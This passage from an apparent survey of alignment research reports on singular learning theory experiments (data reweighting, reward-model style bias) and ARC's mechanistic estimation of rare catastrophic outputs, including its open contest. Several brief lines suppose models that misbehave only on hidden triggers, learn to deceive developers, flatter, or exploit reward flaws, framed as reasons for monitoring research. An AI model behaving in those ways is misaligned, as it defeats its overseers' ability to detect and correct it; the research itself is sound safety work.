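Baker and colleagues measured these responses in the two-layer, 3-million-weight language model from the earlier work on stages. They looked for combinations of heads and kinds of text that varied together. One combination accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. The next accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 percent, but later analysis linked it to the induction circuit, the heads that continue repeated sequences. A pattern this small could easily be a sampling artefact, so it needed a test that didn't rely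 on the same measurements.

### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, an openly released language model with 14 million weights. They recorded how every attention head responded to each of 780,000 tokens in context, then grouped tokens with similar response patterns. The title refers to the technique of identifying a molecule by the frequencies of light it absorbs, with tokens here taking the place of light.

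They found 510 clusters. Asterisks that mean multiplication are in a different cluster from those that mark italics, and the opening bracket in "f(x)" is separate from the one in a multiple-choice option such as "(a)". But "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. The measurements therefore reflect how a token is used as well as which token it is. A language model labeled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. Most clusters in a random sample of 30 had a single theme that described more than 90 percent of their examples.

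Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with a standard method, sparse autoencoders, the dictionaries of directions that other researchers use for steering. They found a matching entry for 259 clusters, or 50.8 percent. The dictionaries came from a different model, Pythia-70M. The researchers warned against reading too much into the rate, because the autoencoders describe a token with several features while the clustering puts it in one group. The matches show some agreement between the methods, but not that either has found the units the network uses.

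Gordon and colleagues found that the clusters from the 14-million-weight model remained coherent in every larger Pythia model they tested, up to 1.4 billion weights. But when they searched for clusters directly in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. A larger model presumably has more structure, so the drop probably reflects a limit of the method. Gordon's team suggests that sampling gets harder and distances get noisier as the number of weights and heads grows.

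### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for more. The classical version divides by the curvature of the loss, which fails for neural networks because the curvature is zero in many directions. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the division with a covariance over nearby weights. The result is almost the same as a susceptibility. The influence function adds weight to one example without changing the others, whereas the susceptibility takes that weight from all the others, which is why its formula subtracts L.

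Kreer and colleagues report that their method matches the best classical influence functions, works on models with billions of weights, and needs computation that grows more slowly with model size. Its advantage is largest when tracing a few specific behaviours, because the classical approximations take a lot of computation to set up. That setup may be worthwhile for someone with a great many queries.

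An example's influence may also depend on when the network sees it. Text with repeated phrases, for instance, probably does little to help an induction head develop until the previous-token heads it relies on have formed. Stagewise data attribution therefore tracks how an example's influence changes during training. Timaeus' *Latest News* lists the main paper on this method, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* by Lee and colleagues, under October 2025.

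### Choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data affects a network, researchers can also specify the change they want in the network and solve for the change in the data that would produce it. Murfet and George Wang of Timaeus called this patterning.

Suppose the researchers want to raise one quantity and have two training examples, with susceptibilities of 3 and 4. To raise the quantity by 1, they would add 0.12 to the weight of the first example and 0.16 to the second, since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. Other combinations would work, but this one has the smallest sum of squares and so changes the data least. With many quantities and examples, a standard matrix operation called the pseudoinverse gives the corresponding answer.

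In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet first tested this on the induction circuit. They used the susceptibilities to identify the tokens linked to the circuit, then retrained the 3-million-parameter model, weighting those tokens at zero, one, two or four times the usual amount. They trained four models at each setting. Induction heads almost never formed when the weight was zero. At four times the usual weight, they formed sooner, and models often had three instead of one or two.

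This provided the independent test of the susceptibilities that had been missing, since the structure in that small remainder predicted what happened in new training runs. It is less impressive as a demonstration of control, because the selected tokens mostly continued repeated sequences. Anyone who knew what induction heads do could have guessed that a model not trained to predict such tokens wouldn't learn to.

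The second experiment is harder to explain that way. Small transformers classified strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could get every training example right by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets of each kind. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because a network that only counts will accept them.

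Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the LLC of the two kinds of network. They wanted to raise the LLC of the unwanted solution, since a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lower LLC when two have equal loss. In separate experiments, they added two kinds of string to the training data. The first is correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. The second has nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but at most points in the string, the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. Both rules reject both kinds of string, so the new examples don't indicate which rule is right.

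They trained 100 networks on each dataset. Networks trained on the original data classified the omitted strings correctly 31 percent of the time on average. With the almost-nested strings added, all 100 networks learned to count, and the average fell to 0.4 percent. With the almost-equal strings, it rose to 49.7 percent.

The first result went as predicted, since the added strings raised the LLC of the nesting solution and hardly changed that of the counting solution. In the second, the networks shifted towards nesting as Wang and Murfet had wanted, but the calculation had not predicted why. They had meant to make counting more complex, but the LLC of both solutions fell, and that of the nesting solution fell much more. They suggested that the change in the data was too large for a formula that describes tiny changes.

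### A reward model that prefers long answers

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) tried the method on a practical problem. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. People choose the longer answer somewhat more often, and reward models tend to exaggerate this into a strong preference for length and formatting.

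They trained a reward model based on the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on about 75,000 such pairs. They tested it on RM-Bench, where a reward model must choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted on Easy questions, the incorrect answer is on Hard questions, and the two match in style on Normal questions. The researchers then calculated a new weight for every training pair, aiming to raise the loss on Easy questions and lower it on Hard ones, and retrained the model. A second version set separate loss targets for five subjects.

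| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, accuracy rose 14.2 points on Hard, fell 14.0 on Easy and barely changed on Normal. The model had become less biased towards style but no better at recognising correct answers. Accuracy on hard chat questions rose from 30 to 66 percent, but on hard coding questions it stayed at 29 percent.

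The same version got worse at questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. Its accuracy on the Easy questions of this type fell from 96 to 52 percent. Wang and colleagues found from the new weights that the method had heavily reduced the influence of 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a long answer to a short refusal. When they restored those pairs to their normal weight and retrained, the model regained about two-thirds of the lost accuracy and kept its gain on Hard. One advantage of working with the data is that researchers can trace a side effect to particular examples and then confirm the link.

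The closest competing method, SteerRM, edits the reward model's activations using sparse autoencoders. Its best gain on Hard was 10.3 points in its main version and 13.2 in a version that used features chosen from RM-Bench itself. Those results come from different reward models, so they aren't directly comparable. SteerRM needs no training, whereas calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors, and each target then required a full retraining. Collecting better data can improve scores far more than either method. Developers who assembled tens of millions of preference pairs have reached 93.5 percent on Hard with a model of similar size.

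Wang and colleagues saved work by reusing the weights. The three-target weights from the 9-billion-parameter model raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. In a Llama model they raised it by only 2.8 points, compared with 9.2 for SteerRM on a Llama-based reward model.

RM-Bench supplied both the targets and the main test, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark was fully held out. The changes to the data were far too large for the formula to predict the size of their effects. Some calculated weights were negative, and for those the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They treat the theory as a guide to the direction of the change, and the benefit of such a large step as an empirical finding.

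### What has reached a billion weights

In early 2025 Timaeus announced that it had scaled its techniques, mainly LLC estimation, to models with billions of weights. It reported that sampling takes more memory than training, but that anyone able to train a model can also sample around it. To its surprise, a few hundred draws often gave consistent estimates even for large models. Borrowing adjustments from modern training algorithms also made the sampler less sensitive to its settings.

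Other measurements have since reached that size, but the most detailed evidence still comes from much smaller models:

| Measurement | Largest model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LLC | Pythia, 6.9 billion | Estimates, with no known mechanism to check them against |
| Susceptibilities of separate attention heads | Pythia, 1.4 billion | Clusters from a small model persist |
| Bayesian influence functions | Billions of weights | Reported to match classical methods |
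| Susceptibilities of benchmark losses | Gemma 2, 9 billion | A reweighting that reduces style bias |
| Reuse of that reweighting | Gemma 2, 27 billion | A similar reduction, with no new susceptibilities |
| Control over whether a known circuit forms | 3 million | Suppressed or strengthened by reweighting tokens |

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) of the University of California, Los Angeles, tested whether the geometry matches a known mechanism in a larger model, the one Pythia-1B uses to match brackets. They first identified the parts of the network responsible, using interventions such as removing a component's output. They then measured the loss around all 144 components at 154 points in training.

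When a component became more important for matching brackets, the loss around its weights tended to become steeper. The median correlation was 0.51, but most of it came from a trend across the whole model. Steepness is also an ordinary measure of curvature that researchers can calculate without singular learning theory. A count of the directions that the data constrain, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component. But it didn't track the growth of a circuit component that had already formed, and someone monitoring a new capability would want a measure that does.

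Ji and colleagues also criticised the standard estimator. They found that, with the usual pull towards the trained weights, the sampler moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions. If the pull is strong enough to prevent that, the estimate reflects only the assumptions built into the sampler. This weakens Timaeus's evidence from consistency, because repeated estimates can agree while describing the wrong region. Wang and colleagues themselves say that the relationship between their samples and the distribution in the theory is not well understood theoretically.

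### Stages in reinforcement learning

Most of this work concerns networks that learn from a fixed set of text or preferences. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the agent's own actions help determine what it learns from. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to this case. It replaced the loss with regret, the reward an agent misses compared with the best possible policy. It also defined a Bayesian-style distribution over policies and proved that the LLC of the regret governs where that distribution concentrates.

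The theory predicts that training moves from simple, high-regret policies to complex, low-regret ones. Elliott and colleagues trained agents in a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares, and found the same "opposing staircases" as in the toy network that arranged its inputs as polygons. As regret fell in sudden steps, the LLC rose.

This brings the theory closer to the kind of training in which shard theorists expected values to form. However, the theorem describes a distribution over policies, while the agents learned by gradient descent, so the old objection that the two differ still applies. The staircases can also show when an agent's policy changed, but not what the new policy aims at.

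### From data to behaviour

Developers influence a model's behaviour mostly through its training data, but two networks can do equally well in training for different reasons, as the bracket networks did. Timaeus argues that, for alignment, developers need to understand how the data lead to the behaviour. In its account, the data determine the shape of the loss, which guides learning and so determines which algorithms the network ends up with. Those algorithms determine how the network behaves in new situations.

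The first link is partly true by definition, since the loss is an average over the data. It is harder to show that researchers can predict how a given change in the data will alter the shape of the loss landscape. In the bracket experiment, one of two such predictions was right.

The evidence that the shape guides learning is mainly the staircases and the stages in small transformers. In a later study of in-context regression, transformers learned a general method and then replaced it with one specialised for their training problems. The researchers explained this change as a trade-off between loss and complexity. All of this assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would prefer. *Patterning* calls that assumption a hypothesis, though the paper's results give some support for it.

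The induction circuit is the best example of the link between the shape and the algorithms, and Pythia-1B is a more doubtful one. The link between algorithms and behaviour depends least on the theory, because researchers can test it by disabling part of a network and seeing how its behaviour changes.

In the reward-model experiment, Wang and colleagues changed the data and measured the model's accuracy, but they didn't identify a mechanism that favoured long answers or show that retraining had removed it. Ordinary influence functions and data selection also try to connect data directly to behaviour, so success at this scale is only weak evidence for the theory's account of why the method works. The bracket experiment comes closest to tracing the whole chain from data to behaviour, with measurements of the data, the LLC and the rule each network learned, but only in tiny networks.

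As of October 2026, no published result appears to have changed how a developer trains a frontier model. The founders of Resolution, the nonprofit that Murfet and other Timaeus researchers joined, wrote in announcing it that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected deep learning at frontier scale. At the start of 2025, Timaeus had planned to reach models with tens of billions of weights that year, possibly hundreds of billions, and to show concrete safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months. It had also planned to finish two projects with the UK's AI Security Institute by April, one on whether models pass tests by memorising the answers and one on how far a thief could compress stolen weights. Its list of papers up to January 2026 includes one on compression, from October 2025, but no title about memorised tests.

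### Knobs without settings

Resolution's founders also describe a limit that larger models would not remove. They say singular learning theory might provide "the knobs", meaning when and how to intervene in training, but not a account of how the model should behave. They hope that scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, will supply that.

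The reward-model experiment took its setting from a benchmark whose creators already knew the correct answers. Wang and colleagues expect targets such as flattery, or exploiting flaws in a reward, to be harder to specify because they are mixed up with signs of real quality. Nobody could write such a benchmark for cases that people can't judge at all. Research on eliciting latent knowledge began with this problem, and better control over training data doesn't solve it.

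### Work for engineers and work for theorists

New engineers can already make sampling use less compute, tune it for other models, compare it with standard methods, and try new targets for patterning. Much of this work requires little algebraic geometry, and a 2025 benchmark from Timaeus lets people test new samplers against one another.

Timaeus grew from four people to eight between October 2023 and early 2025. The Los Angeles study is better evidence that others can join, because it used its own version of the measurements to criticise the original. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies the method outside language models.

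Theorists still have several questions to answer. The susceptibility estimator has been proven accurate only in the limit of large amounts of data, and nobody has a good account of its error on a real dataset. Wang and colleagues say they are still looking for a principled way to handle negative weights. Engineers can run larger experiments in the meantime, but they can't tell from a successful result alone whether the sampler measured what the theorems describe.

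## Heuristic arguments as estimation problems, 2024–2026

By 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a long list of properties that a heuristic explanation should have, but no task for measuring its progress. Estimating how often a network produces a very rare output, such as a disastrous one, became that task.

### Rare outputs of small transformers

In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC compared several ways of making such estimates. They gave random text to transformers with one, two or four layers and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true frequencies, then selected tokens that were the top choice between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually miss a one-in-a-million token and estimate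 its frequency as zero.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which samples more of the inputs that make the target token more likely, then gives them less weight to correct for the oversampling. An input sampled 1,000 times more often than normal counts for a thousandth as much. One version used gradients to change the odds of each token in the input. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, favouring those that gave the target token a high score.

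The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton called activation extrapolation, ran the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from its final activations. One fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other split the final activations into two roughly independent parts and recombined parts from different inputs. This turned 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion combinations, some of which might produce the token even if none of the original inputs did.

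They scored each estimate with the formula

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the formula punishes false reassurance more.

Both kinds of method did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, which searches for bad inputs, did better overall than activation extrapolation, which is closer to ARC's theory. ARC still had a reason to continue, because a search only helps if it can find the bad inputs. For example, a network might misbehave only when its input contains the answer to a code-breaking problem that nobody can solve in advance. The extrapolation methods were also a weak test of the theory, since they used only the end of the network's computation and did not follow it from layer to layer.

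### Finding the explanation

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, published a sequence of posts in 2025 about obstacles to the agenda, and ARC publicised the posts on its blog. One obstacle was finding an explanation for a trained network. Even if a good explanation exists, it is little use if the search for it would take impractically long.

Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so well that nobody with realistic computing power could learn anything from its code beyond its output for each input. If the same happened to a network, we could learn nothing more from studying its finished weights than from running it.

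ARC's answer in *Competing with sampling* (2025) is a second algorithm that observes every step of the network's training and builds up the explanation as it goes. If this algorithm takes as long as the training itself, the total cost doubles, which ARC would accept to avoid a catastrophe. But ARC had no such algorithm for ordinary networks. In June 2026 ARC's Mike Winer, speaking for himself, wrote that Matolcsi's posts predated much of what ARC now considered central. The newer ideas clarify what an explanation has to achieve, but they leave Matolcsi's question about how to find one largely open.

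### The matching sampling principle

The central new idea was the matching sampling principle (MSP). Sampling estimates a network's average output by running the network on N random inputs and taking the mean, with an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. The MSP is the conjecture that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate in about the same time, if the estimator is also given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and no person needs to understand it.

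ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is that an estimate must never rely on the assumption that unchecked outputs resemble checked ones. Winer illustrates the rule with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, some of which have an even number of prime factors and some an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 in the even group and 480 in the odd group. Extrapolating from that sample gives the even group a 4 percent lead overall. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that the groups balance and adjusts only for the numbers checked, which gives the even group a total lead of 40 in a billion. If the even group really is ahead by 4 percent, ARC expects there to be a reason, which the explanation should include.

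The first version of the principle allowed an explanation that simply stated the answer. To prevent this, ARC now requires the estimator to answer a question chosen at random from a large family, and averages the error over those questions. A short explanation can describe the structure that all the answers depend on, but is too short to list the answers.

The principle requires the estimator only to do as well as sampling, because some facts have no explanation. In one of ARC's examples, a circuit has 100 inputs but only the first ten affect its output. Those ten have 1,024 possible combinations, and the circuit happens to output "true" for 49 percent of them. The estimator can use an explanation of why the other 90 inputs don't matter, but it still has to check the combinations. If it has time to check only 512, it will do slightly better than sampling.

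Structure can make a much larger difference. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, and each holds once in a million cases. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one catastrophe. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. ARC hopes that an estimator that only matches sampling in the worst case will do much better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure.

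ARC adopted the MSP mainly because it gave researchers a standard for deciding when an estimator was good enough, which they had lacked before 2025. They could now choose a type of network and either prove that their method matched sampling or run both and compare. The general conjecture is harder to test because it claims that an estimator exists, and repeated failure could just mean that nobody has found it yet. People may also disagree about whether a successful method counts as mechanistic.

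### From one neuron to many layers

In the simplest case, a single neuron receives a number x drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The neuron outputs x if it is positive and 0 otherwise, a rule called ReLU. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The standard deviation of the output is 0.584, so an estimate of the average from 10,000 samples has a standard error of 0.584/√10,000, or about 0.006. It would take more than a million samples to be reasonably sure of the third decimal place.

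The rest of the first layer is just as easy. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of independent normal inputs, which is also normal. The second layer is harder because its inputs have been through ReLU, which turned half of them into zeros.

Suppose a second-layer neuron receives the output of one first-layer neuron minus the output of another, and the two are independent. This difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.826. If it followed a normal distribution, the neuron's average output would be 0.399 × 0.826, or 0.329. The true average is 0.282. The normal distribution has the right mean and standard deviation but the wrong shape, since the actual difference is exactly zero a quarter of the time.

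Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth how heavy its tails are compared with a normal distribution. In the example, a standard correction that uses the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate by 5 percent, from 0.329 to 0.313, about a third of the way to the correct answer. Estimation is easier in wider networks, where each neuron adds up more terms. If the neuron in the example instead added up 100 independent differences of this kind, scaled to keep the same spread, the total would be much closer to normal and the correction would be only 0.05 percent.

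Neurons in the same layer also share inputs, so their outputs rise and fall together. Joint cumulants measure this for pairs, triples and larger groups of neurons. If the order of the neurons counts, a layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 joint cumulants for pairs, 16.8 million for triples and 4.3 billion for groups of four. Tracking them all through a large network would take too much computation.

Cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022, uses the known cumulants of a network's inputs to estimate those of the first layer, then uses the first layer's to estimate the second layer's, and so on to the output. At each layer it ignores the cumulants of groups of neurons above a chosen size. Roughly, ARC raised that size until the number of cumulants reached the number of samples used by the sampling method it was compared with. At a width of 256, a comparison with 100,000 samples would allow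 pairs, and one with 20 million would allow triples. Errors carry over from each layer to the next, so the method gets worse as networks get deeper.

### Random networks and random products

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which summarises a paper from May 2026, reports the strongest result so far. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which every neuron in a layer feeds into every neuron in the next. The weights were random, as they are before training. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's best algorithms were more accurate than sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

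ARC also proved that at a fixed depth, its algorithm's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width. To reach a squared error of about ε² in a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof applies when the required accuracy is high enough, and it doesn't establish how wide a network has to be before the algorithm is faster than sampling. The computation the algorithm needs also grows faster with depth than the computation sampling needs. In practice, the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC did little to optimize the code.

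The advantage was larger for rare outputs. Ordinary sampling with N samples gives almost no information about probabilities well below 1/N. With a similar amount of arithmetic, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than 1/N to within 30 percent. Wu and Hilton had been looking for this kind of improvement in 2024, though they had tested trained language models and these networks were random.

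ARC also trained a small network to imitate another by reducing an estimate of the difference between them, without running either on any examples. The results were no better than those of ordinary training, but they showed that the idea could work. ARC hopes that training a powerful model this way would make it possible to penalise a disaster that never occurs among the training examples.

Its other successes involved averages of random products. In one example, several random planes pass through the centre of a sphere, and one side of each is chosen. The estimator's target is the share of the sphere on the chosen side of all of them. At each point on the sphere, a plane contributes a factor of 1 if the point is on its chosen side and 0 if not, and the share is the average of the product of these factors. Two planes at right angles leave a quarter of the sphere, and two whose chosen sides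 face directions 60 degrees apart leave a third. For many planes in many dimensions, ARC's estimator adds one plane at a time and keeps a simple polynomial approximation of the product so far.

Similar methods estimate how often a random logical formula is true. They also estimate the permanent, a relative of the determinant, for a matrix filled at random with 1 and −1. In 2025 ARC could not yet handle planes that a learning algorithm had chosen, a problem closer to the case that matters for alignment.

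### Trained networks with ten to 432 weights

ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, so that other researchers could try to explain them. ARC has spent the most time on networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Full explanation, much cheaper than sampling |
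| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling, and the explanation is more or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial explanation, with no estimate that matches sampling |

The smallest network divides its possible inputs into six regions. In four of them, the signs and sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network compares the numbers almost perfectly, because two coefficients that should be equal differ by only one part in 2,048. It can make mistakes only in a thin wedge between its dividing line and the correct one. The wedge covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the possible inputs, or one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate.

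ARC counted about 40 bits of surprise in this explanation: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the first four regions and 22 for the near-perfect match in the other two. It thought training had probably selected the network with about that much precision, so there was little left to explain. But as the list gets longer, checking regions one at a time soon becomes impossible, because the number of regions grows exponentially.

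The network with 432 weights has 16 neurons that update as it reads ten numbers. ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. One tracks the largest number so far, apart from the latest, and others compute the maximum with one particular number left out. These values are useful because the maximum without the largest number is the second-largest. ARC then built its own 22-neuron network on this principle, and it was 99 percent accurate.

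Most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, and ARC could not match them to its handmade design. It also had no way to track the errors in its approximations. The network is small, and GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many weights. ARC invited others to estimate the network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and said it would consider success on most of the larger models in the collection a major breakthrough. Since one estimate could be right by luck, it suggested testing a method on many copies of the network with slightly altered weights.

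### What trained networks still need

The algorithm for random networks assumes that activations are nearly normal and that the simplest deviations matter most. Training can make particular complicated deviations important, and the estimator then needs advice about which to track. ARC compares its progress to a proof by induction in which it has the base case (the network before training) but not the inductive step (a rule for updating the advice after each weight change).

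One proposal is to describe a distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have been drawn. An estimator for random networks could then treat the trained network as a typical sample from it. ARC doubts that this works exactly as stated. As of 2025, it had made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained, but it had not finished the solution.

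Winer uses AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, to explain what good advice might look like. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce the network, so in one sense they describe it completely. But using that description requires repeating the training. Winer suggests adding longer descriptions that take less time to run. He admits that these ideas are half-baked because ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

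Another difficulty is that researchers can't calculate the distribution of real inputs from a model's weights. A chatbot's weights don't show how often people ask it for homework help, for example, so researchers have to collect examples. Winer thinks this is acceptable because, deliberate tampering aside, nothing has shaped the world's data to deceive developers, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. Researchers could use samples to learn about the inputs and still study the model through its weights.

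The single neuron shows why this could still be better than ordinary sampling. Suppose its inputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, whose true value is 0. Averaging the neuron's outputs on T inputs gives a squared error of about 0.34/T. Estimating the mean of the same inputs, then calculating the neuron's average output from that estimate, gives about 0.25/T, or 27 percent less. This gain depends on knowing that the inputs are normal. ARC would need a comparable description of all the text people might send to a chatbot, and Winer says ARC has spent very little time on such problems.

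### An open contest

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning competitions, opened the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the network's last layer. ARC said that its own methods broke down in deep networks and that it was very confident other people could improve them. It announced at least $100,000 in prizes, and AIcrowd raised the total to more than $150,000 in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

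| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Operations allowed per network | Main prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 68 billion | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 272 billion | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 trillion | $100,000 |

The contest counts arithmetic operations, so a faster computer gives no advantage. As AIcrowd explains, the score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, with a minimum multiplier of one half. Lower scores are better. One Phase 1 entry, by skye_nygaard (2026), had an error of 2.42 × 10⁻⁷ and used 64 percent of the budget, for a score of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷. The organisers' reference figure for ordinary sampling was 6.47 × 10⁻⁷, about 4.2 times higher. (Most entrants are known only by their usernames.)

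Entrants could use any method, including sampling, and ARC encouraged them to use language models. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic, but AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling.

Several of the strongest published entries replaced random inputs with carefully chosen ones. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) used the fact that doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output. The program can therefore calculate the effect of an input's length exactly and only has to average over directions. It can do this more accurately with directions spread evenly over a sphere than with random ones. Such methods use the network's structure, but ARC wouldn't call them mechanistic,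 because they still assume that the directions they try are representative of the rest.

jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the published entries with the help of a language model. The survey is unofficial, and its scores come from before the organisers' final tests on new networks. It describes a mechanistic method from a group called Team Puffi that improved on ARC's. On 30 networks, the method's error was 77 percent lower than that of a version of cumulant propagation that tracks groups of three, and 48 percent lower than that of one that tracks groups of four. Its error was still about eight times that of a well-chosen set of directions, and its contest score was about 2.5 times worse than the reference for ordinary sampling.

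An entrant called ednacob led at the end of Phase 1 with a score of 1.85 × 10⁻⁸, about 35 times better than ordinary sampling, but had not published an explanation. Two entries with even lower scores had disappeared from the public leaderboard when the organisers recalculated it. As of early October 2026, AIcrowd had not announced the Phase 1 winners, and Phase 2 was open until 17 October.

For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, partly to help methods like cumulant propagation. This makes sense if the purpose is to develop such methods, since ARC's theory is about wide networks, but it makes the contest a weaker test of whether mechanistic methods are best in general. The Phase 1 results count against ARC's expectation that the best methods for this problem would avoid sampling. They don't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that a suitable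 estimator exists.

### How much of the work can be divided

Winer calls the search for new estimators "extremely parallelizable". ARC could ask one academic to extend the method to transformers, another to study simple computer programs, and a third to work on a problem from condensed matter physics. Each could use knowledge of their own field without having to solve alignment or wait for the others.

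The contest supports this for random networks. A program scores the entries, whereas in ARC's 2022 competition on eliciting latent knowledge, ARC staff had to find a flaw in each proposal by hand. Participants also built on one another's work. One of the most accurate published entries combined two other teams' ideas, and jamesrahenry answered another entrant's open question about how width and depth affect the comparison with sampling. On networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, a simple analytic method and plain sampling roughly tied when given equal and fairly small amounts of computation. On wider networks, the analytic method stayed ahead to greater depths.

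Some effort was wasted, as in 2022. According to jamesrahenry, four teams separately built the same set of 66,048 directions. Much of the best work also remained private. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites an entrant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions had better scores than his own, nearly all of them without a published description. Prizes for the best score give people a reason to keep their methods secret, so ARC offered separate prizes for ideas. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants. The scoring program can't judge which ideas are useful, so ARC's researchers will have to read the reports and decide.

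Other parts of the agenda are much harder to share. Winer says the work on real inputs currently needs too much background for outsiders, though he thinks ARC could eventually divide it up. He knows of few people who understand both ARC's methods and the wider field well enough to work on what a model should be trained to do. Nobody has yet defined the structure-finding problem clearly enough to build a contest around it. His phrase therefore describes the base case of ARC's analogy, and the inductive step still depends on a small group finding the right concepts.

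### What became of eliciting latent knowledge

In Winer's account, ARC no longer treats eliciting latent knowledge as a separate goal. ARC hopes to monitor a model's training, turn the structure it finds into advice, estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and train the model to reduce that chance. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC proposed in 2022 as an approach to eliciting latent knowledge, is now optional. Winer writes that nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture and that he couldn't begin to explain how it would work, but he adds that many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

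ARC can reasonably say it has postponed the old goal. Every network is random before it is trained, so random networks are a natural place to start, and anomaly detection would need good explanations of normal behaviour anyway. The new plan also keeps part of the original idea. Suppose a model learns a scientific fact that no human knows and could use it to cause harm. If the advice records each fact as the model learns it, the estimate should reflect the danger, even if nobody translates the fact into human terms. Winer still describes anomaly detection as a way to tell whether the world looks good because it is good or because somebody has hacked the cameras, which was the question about the diamond in the vault.

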